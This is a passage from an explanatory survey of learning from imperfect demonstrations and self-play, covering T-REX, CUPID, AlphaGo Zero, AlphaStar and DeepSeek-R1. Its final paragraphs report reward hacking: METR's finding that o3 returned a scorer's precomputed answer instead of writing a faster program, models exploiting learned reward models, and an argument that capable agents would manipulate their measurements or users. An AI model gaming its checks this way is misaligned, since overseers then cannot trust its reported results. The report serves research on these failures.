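They also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to outperform its demonstrator. Let J\* be the best possible return and J_D the demonstrator's, both under the true reward. Let e be the learned reward's largest error in any state, and let d be the largest difference between the learner's policy and the best policy in the discounted total of any feature. The learner does better if

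J\* − J_D > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01, the last term is 2. For comparison, the highest possible return is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A poor demonstrator therefore leaves more room for error than a good one. But d is small only if the learner already behaves much like the best policy, so the condition doesn't help much in predicting which tasks the method will work on.

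*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that noise may not steadily worsen performance in more complex tasks. This could plausibly happen with the cloned Mario that walked into an obstacle and stayed there. A few random button presses might free him, and D-REX would then rank the run that got stuck above the one that got further.

### Rewards for behaviour that nobody ranked

Both methods train the reward model on poor behaviour and then use it to score much better behaviour. Its predictions for the better behaviour could be badly wrong, and because the reward model stays fixed, those errors would remain.

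Brown and colleagues tested T-REX's reward models on recordings of agents that had trained for longer and played better than any demonstrator. The predicted rewards tracked the true scores well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and poorly in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. On the simulated ant, where T-REX fell short of the best demonstration, the match was also weaker than on the other robots.

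This is encouraging, but it is an easier test than the reward model faces in use. The better players had trained on the true score, so their training did not push them to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as training on the learned reward does. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), which Brown co-wrote, found that optimising a wrongly learned reward drives the agent into situations unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the predicted reward is high but the true reward is low. Irrelevant features that correlate with good behaviour, noise in the preferences and information missing from the observations all made this worse. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models failed in the same way.

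Extrapolating from a ranking therefore seems safest when someone can check the resulting behaviour and add it to the ranking if it is bad. These checks remove much of T-REX's convenience and make it similar to Christiano and colleagues' method, in which people give comparisons throughout training.

### People are harder to learn from than programs

Partly trained agents are convenient demonstrators, but their mistakes may not resemble people's. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared data from such agents with data from people. It tested plain cloning, cloning with a network that remembers earlier observations, and batch reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded actions and rewards without practising.

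On machine-made recordings of a robot lifting a cube, a batch method called BCQ succeeded 91 percent of the time and plain cloning 65 percent. On human recordings, plain cloning usually did better than BCQ. The table gives success rates, in percent, for fitting a square nut onto a rod.

| Human demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the two worst operators | 22.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 |
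| 100 from the two best operators | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Both sets together | 46.7 | 73.3 | 15.3 |
| 200 from one experienced operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |

Adding the worst operators' demonstrations to the best ones hurt plain cloning but helped the network with memory, so whether flawed data does harm depends on the learner as well as the data. In another dataset, one operator recorded 100 successful attempts at moving a can and 100 in which they deliberately threw it outside the bin. Trained on this data, BCQ, a batch reinforcement learning method, succeeded only 45 percent of the time and plain cloning 64 percent, even though BCQ uses the rewards, which should have helped it ignore the bad examples.

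### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Robot developers can also remove harmful demonstrations from the training data. These are hard to identify, because a demonstration that looks clumsy may still be useful. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a demonstration's effect on the trained robot instead of its appearance. The researchers train a policy, run it 25 to 100 times, and record each run as a success (+1) or a failure (−1). They then use the network's gradients to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's actions. Contributing to actions in successful runs raises a demonstration's score, and contributing to actions in failed runs lowers it. The demonstrations with the lowest scores are the ones to remove.

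In one test, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like container. In two thirds of the demonstrations the robot slid the bin, and in the rest it picked the bin up and moved it first. The policy learned only to slide, and it failed every time when the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin. After CUPID rebalanced the data, the policy succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of attempts. In another test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf without toppling a book stacked on top. It succeeded in 44 percent of attempts because of causal confusion, as the background colour in the recordings tended to go with one way of pulling. Removing the misleading demonstrations raised this to 84 percent. Each rate comes from 25 attempts.

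Methods that score demonstration quality did badly on both tasks. They rated picking up the bin lower than sliding it because picking it up involves more varied movements, even though it is the more robust strategy. These methods did help when the problem was clumsy demonstrators, as in tying a rope around a cleat.

The effect of removing demonstrations depends on the task. In simulation, about 15 percent of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, and a policy for a two-armed task did better with less than a third of them. But for the square nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Agia and colleagues also leave open how many demonstrations to remove.

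Newer methods try to reduce the work or improve the selection. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) needs no robot runs, and selects the recorded actions that most help a policy predict a small set of good demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) is meant for robots taught by non-experts, and reports retaining better demonstrations than CUPID as more are removed. This may not be an advantage, since Agia and colleagues found that the sets with the highest quality ratings didn't produce the most successful policies.

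Sometimes the movement in a demonstration is fine and only the instruction paired with it is wrong. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) looked for recordings whose written instruction didn't match what the robot did. A real robot trained on all the data succeeded 73.8 percent of the time. Removing the mismatched recordings raised this to 78.8 percent, although the robot got worse at placing objects because it had less data to learn from. Correcting their instructions instead raised the success rate to 90 percent.

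## Beyond human skill: AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Choosing the best demonstrations doesn't help when a task requires more skill than any demonstrator has. An imitator learns to do what its demonstrators would do, so nothing in its training favours a better move that none of them would play. Silver and Hassabis (2017) pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge can also be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. DeepMind's programs for the board game Go come close to a controlled test of what human examples add, because AlphaGo began by learning from them and AlphaGo Zero used none.

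In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a computer cannot search every possible game.

### Imitation first, then self-play

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) began with behavioural cloning. They trained a network on 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict the player's next move. It predicted 57.0 percent of moves correctly in positions it had not trained on, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier program.

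A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. It beat the pure imitator in more than 80 percent of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 percent of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. The best earlier imitator had won 11 percent against Pachi.

AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Human games were poor training data because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

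During a game, AlphaGo simulated possible continuations and used the networks to decide which ones to explore. The network trained only to imitate human moves guided this search better than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose from a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

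### Search, self-play and retraining

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that starts with random weights. For each position it outputs a probability p for every move and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. Training repeats these steps:

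1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations from the current position, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. It chooses a move according to how often the simulations tried each one. It records the position, each move's share of the simulations (π) and, after the game, the result (z).
3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
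4. If the new network beats the current best one in more than 55 percent of 400 test games, it takes over the self-play.

At each point in a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, and P is the network's probability for the move. The number of times the search has tried this move is n, the total for all moves is N, and c is a constant. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the search has tried them 95 and 5 times. With c = 1, the second terms are about 0.06 and 0.50. The search will try the less-tried move next unless the other has an average value at least 0.44 higher.

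Aside from a small penalty on large weights, the loss for each position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over all moves. Suppose the network initially gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, but the search finds that the second leads to better positions and spends 1,120 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then moves the network's probability for that move from 30 towards 70 percent. The next search starts from a better guess, so it can spend more of its simulations on good continuations.

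AlphaGo Zero's training is close to DAgger, with the search as the expert. When the learner reaches a position, the search labels it with a better move than the learner would have picked. Unlike a human expert, the search improves whenever the learner does.

### What did the human games add?

AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself, while the version that had defeated Lee Sedol had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero then beat that version in all 100 games they played, using 4 of Google's specialised processors while the older program used 48.

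The score is weak evidence about the effect of human examples because the programs also had different networks. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added around 600 points on the Elo rating scale. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and a lead of 1,200, the sum of the two gains, is enough to win nearly all of them.

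A second AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network, trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online, used the same learning algorithm and kind of network as Zero but began with human games. The match would come close to isolating the effect of those games if Master had not also relied on hand-made descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions.

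For the closest comparison, the researchers used only human games to train a network of the same design as the three-day AlphaGo Zero. The human-trained network played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54.3 percent correct against AlphaGo Zero's 49.0 percent. Better predictions had made the 2016 program much stronger, so prediction accuracy is a useful proxy for skill among weak players, but it stops being useful once the learner is better than the people it is predicting.

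Silver and colleagues' table shows that the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win professional games, with an error of 0.177 compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. They nevertheless write that the human-trained network was better at this too.

The human-trained network was not trained further by self-play, so this comparison shows that self-play works better than imitation alone, but not that imitation is a bad way to start. The human games also came from a server for amateurs, and training on better games might have made the network stronger.

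AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to favor previously unknown variations. Ladders, long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Human examples would presumably have taught it ladders sooner, but it might then have taken longer to find the new corner sequences.

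### Why Go is a special case

AlphaGo Zero needed no demonstrations of the goal because the rules of Go define it. The player with more points at the end wins, and a program can count the points without error. The score in CoastRunners was just as easy to compute, but it rewarded something other than winning the race. Most tasks that people would like to give a robot have no exact rule for success, and AlphaGo Zero's success doesn't show how to write one.

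The rules also let the program simulate the exact result of any move, which a robot handling cloth can't do. Agents failed at Montezuma's Revenge because random play almost never earns a reward. Self-play in Go avoids this problem. Every game has a winner and both sides are equally strong, so even a random player wins about half the time.

A later DeepMind program, AlphaStar, went back to human examples. It played StarCraft II, in which players build up an economy and command armies in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). Like Go, StarCraft has a clear winner, so the recordings were needed for exploration rather than to explain the goal.

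A player chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and makes thousands of choices in a game. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages it from building them again. To discover that aircraft can be better, it would have to carry out a precise plan over thousands of steps, which random variation will hardly ever produce. Human players had already worked out many of these strategies.

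Trained only by imitation, AlphaStar ranked above 84 percent of human players. Its average rating was 3,699, although the last part of this training used only winning games by players rated above 6,200. An imitator can therefore perform far worse than its demonstrators, even with plenty of data. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of players.

During those 44 days, a penalty kept AlphaStar's choices close to the imitator's, and some games gave an extra reward for following a strategy from a human recording. Smaller experiments on a single map measured the effect of these additions. Agents trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, and agents that only imitated reached 936. Agents that started from the imitator and then practised reached only 1,020, but those that also had the penalty and the extra reward reached 1,540. As with Nair and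 colleagues' block-stacking robot, the demonstrations helped most when they continued to influence the agent during practice.

Hand-written shaping rewards can also solve such exploration problems, although agents can exploit them. OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, relied on shaping rewards instead of demonstrations.

### Tasks that people cannot judge

People can often judge how well a task is done even if they can't do it themselves, as with the simulated robot's backflip. In Go, few people can tell whether an unusual move by AlphaGo Zero is good, but anyone who knows the rules can check who won.

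Other tasks are too hard for people either to do well or to judge. Suppose an AI system proposes a transport plan for a large city. The plan runs to thousands of pages, and its main effects will appear over decades. Planners could demonstrate how to write one, but the system would then learn to plan about as well as they do. They could compare two plans, but they might prefer the one with the more persuasive summary. Waiting to see which plan works better would take too long.

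Two papers from 2018 propose ways to extend what people can judge. *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei) proposes iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the person can use the improved model on harder questions. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's loop, with the person and the copies replacing the search, but it depends on people being able to split questions well. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges which one argued more honestly and usefully. This method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

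### Language models without demonstrations of reasoning

Mathematics problems with known answers resemble Go because a program can check the result without checking the steps that led to it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used such problems, along with programming and logic tasks, to train a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers normally train a model on worked examples before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They argue that written solutions often leave out where people checked their work and changed their minds.

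For each question, the model writes 16 answers. An answer earns one reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely, along with whatever reasoning led to them. If all 16 are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

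The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. Before this training, the model answered 15.6 percent of questions correctly on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. If it has that chance of answering a particular question correctly on each attempt, it has a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it were right only once in a thousand attempts, that chance would be under 2 percent.

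R1-Zero's score on AIME rose to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although it was given no examples of this during reinforcement learning.

Despite its similar name, R1-Zero started from a trained base model, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. The base model had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including a lot of mathematics and code. The researchers acknowledge that this text contained many examples of reasoning, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In this respect R1-Zero is closer to the original AlphaGo, which imitated people before it practised.

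### What demonstrations were still good for

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It had also been trained only on problems with checkable answers, so it was weaker at writing and general questions. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers went back to the base model and trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, another round of supervised fine-tuning and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The table gives scores in percent.

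| Test | R1-Zero | After the first demonstrations | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (general requests, judged by GPT-4) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 92.3 |

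The demonstrations greatly improved how well the model followed instructions, but at that stage it reasoned worse than R1-Zero. Later training made up the difference on AIME but not on the Chinese competition or the science questions. The demonstrations taught the model how people want an answer to look, which the correctness reward did not measure. Another reward for writing in a single language made the answers easier to read but slightly less accurate.

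Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared imitation and reinforcement learning more directly. Starting from the same partly trained model, they continued training either by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computing. In one task, the model followed written directions through a city. It was trained to answer with compass directions such as "north" and tested on relative ones such as "left". Its accuracy per step in the test was 80.8 percent at the start. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8 percent, while more imitation lowered it to 1.3 percent, probably because the model kept answering with compass directions.

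The gains were smaller in a card game where the model had to combine four cards to make 24. When the value of the face cards changed, reinforcement learning raised success from 11.5 to 15.0 percent, while imitation lowered it to 3.4 percent. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning depended on letting the model revise its answer after a program had checked it. The improvement was about half a point with one check and six points with ten.

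However, Chu and colleagues still needed some imitation. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to their base model in the card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses, and the checking program could not extract answers from them, so the model received no useful reward to learn from. They attribute the contrast with R1-Zero to the different base model. Too much imitation was also a problem, because reinforcement learning could not restore a model that had already overfitted to the training rule.

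The source of the demonstrations matters as well. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites work in which small models reasoned better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning. A small model can therefore reach a high level of skill by imitation if the model it imitates has already learned through practice.

### Where the reward comes from

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want to extend this approach well beyond mathematics. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems have used up much of the best human data and cannot surpass people by imitating them. They argue that future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world. A fitness assistant, for example, might be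 rewarded based on the user's heart rate and sleep, and the user's feedback would help correct the choice of measurements.

Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a sufficiently capable agent would learn to manipulate the measurements, or the user who gives the feedback. His argument seems stronger wherever the reward is only a proxy. Silver and Sutton are probably right that practice can take systems beyond human skill, but AlphaGo Zero could safely maximize its reward only because winning was all anyone wanted from it.

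DeepSeek's researchers similarly avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because they had seen models exploit them during long training runs. In R1's final stage, they used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. They regard tasks whose answers can't be reliably checked, such as writing, as an open problem for pure reinforcement learning.

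Automatic checks can be exploited too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason through reinforcement learning, cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 percent) at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed. On a broader set of tasks, the rate was only 0.7 percent. METR suggests that the difference may be partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks.
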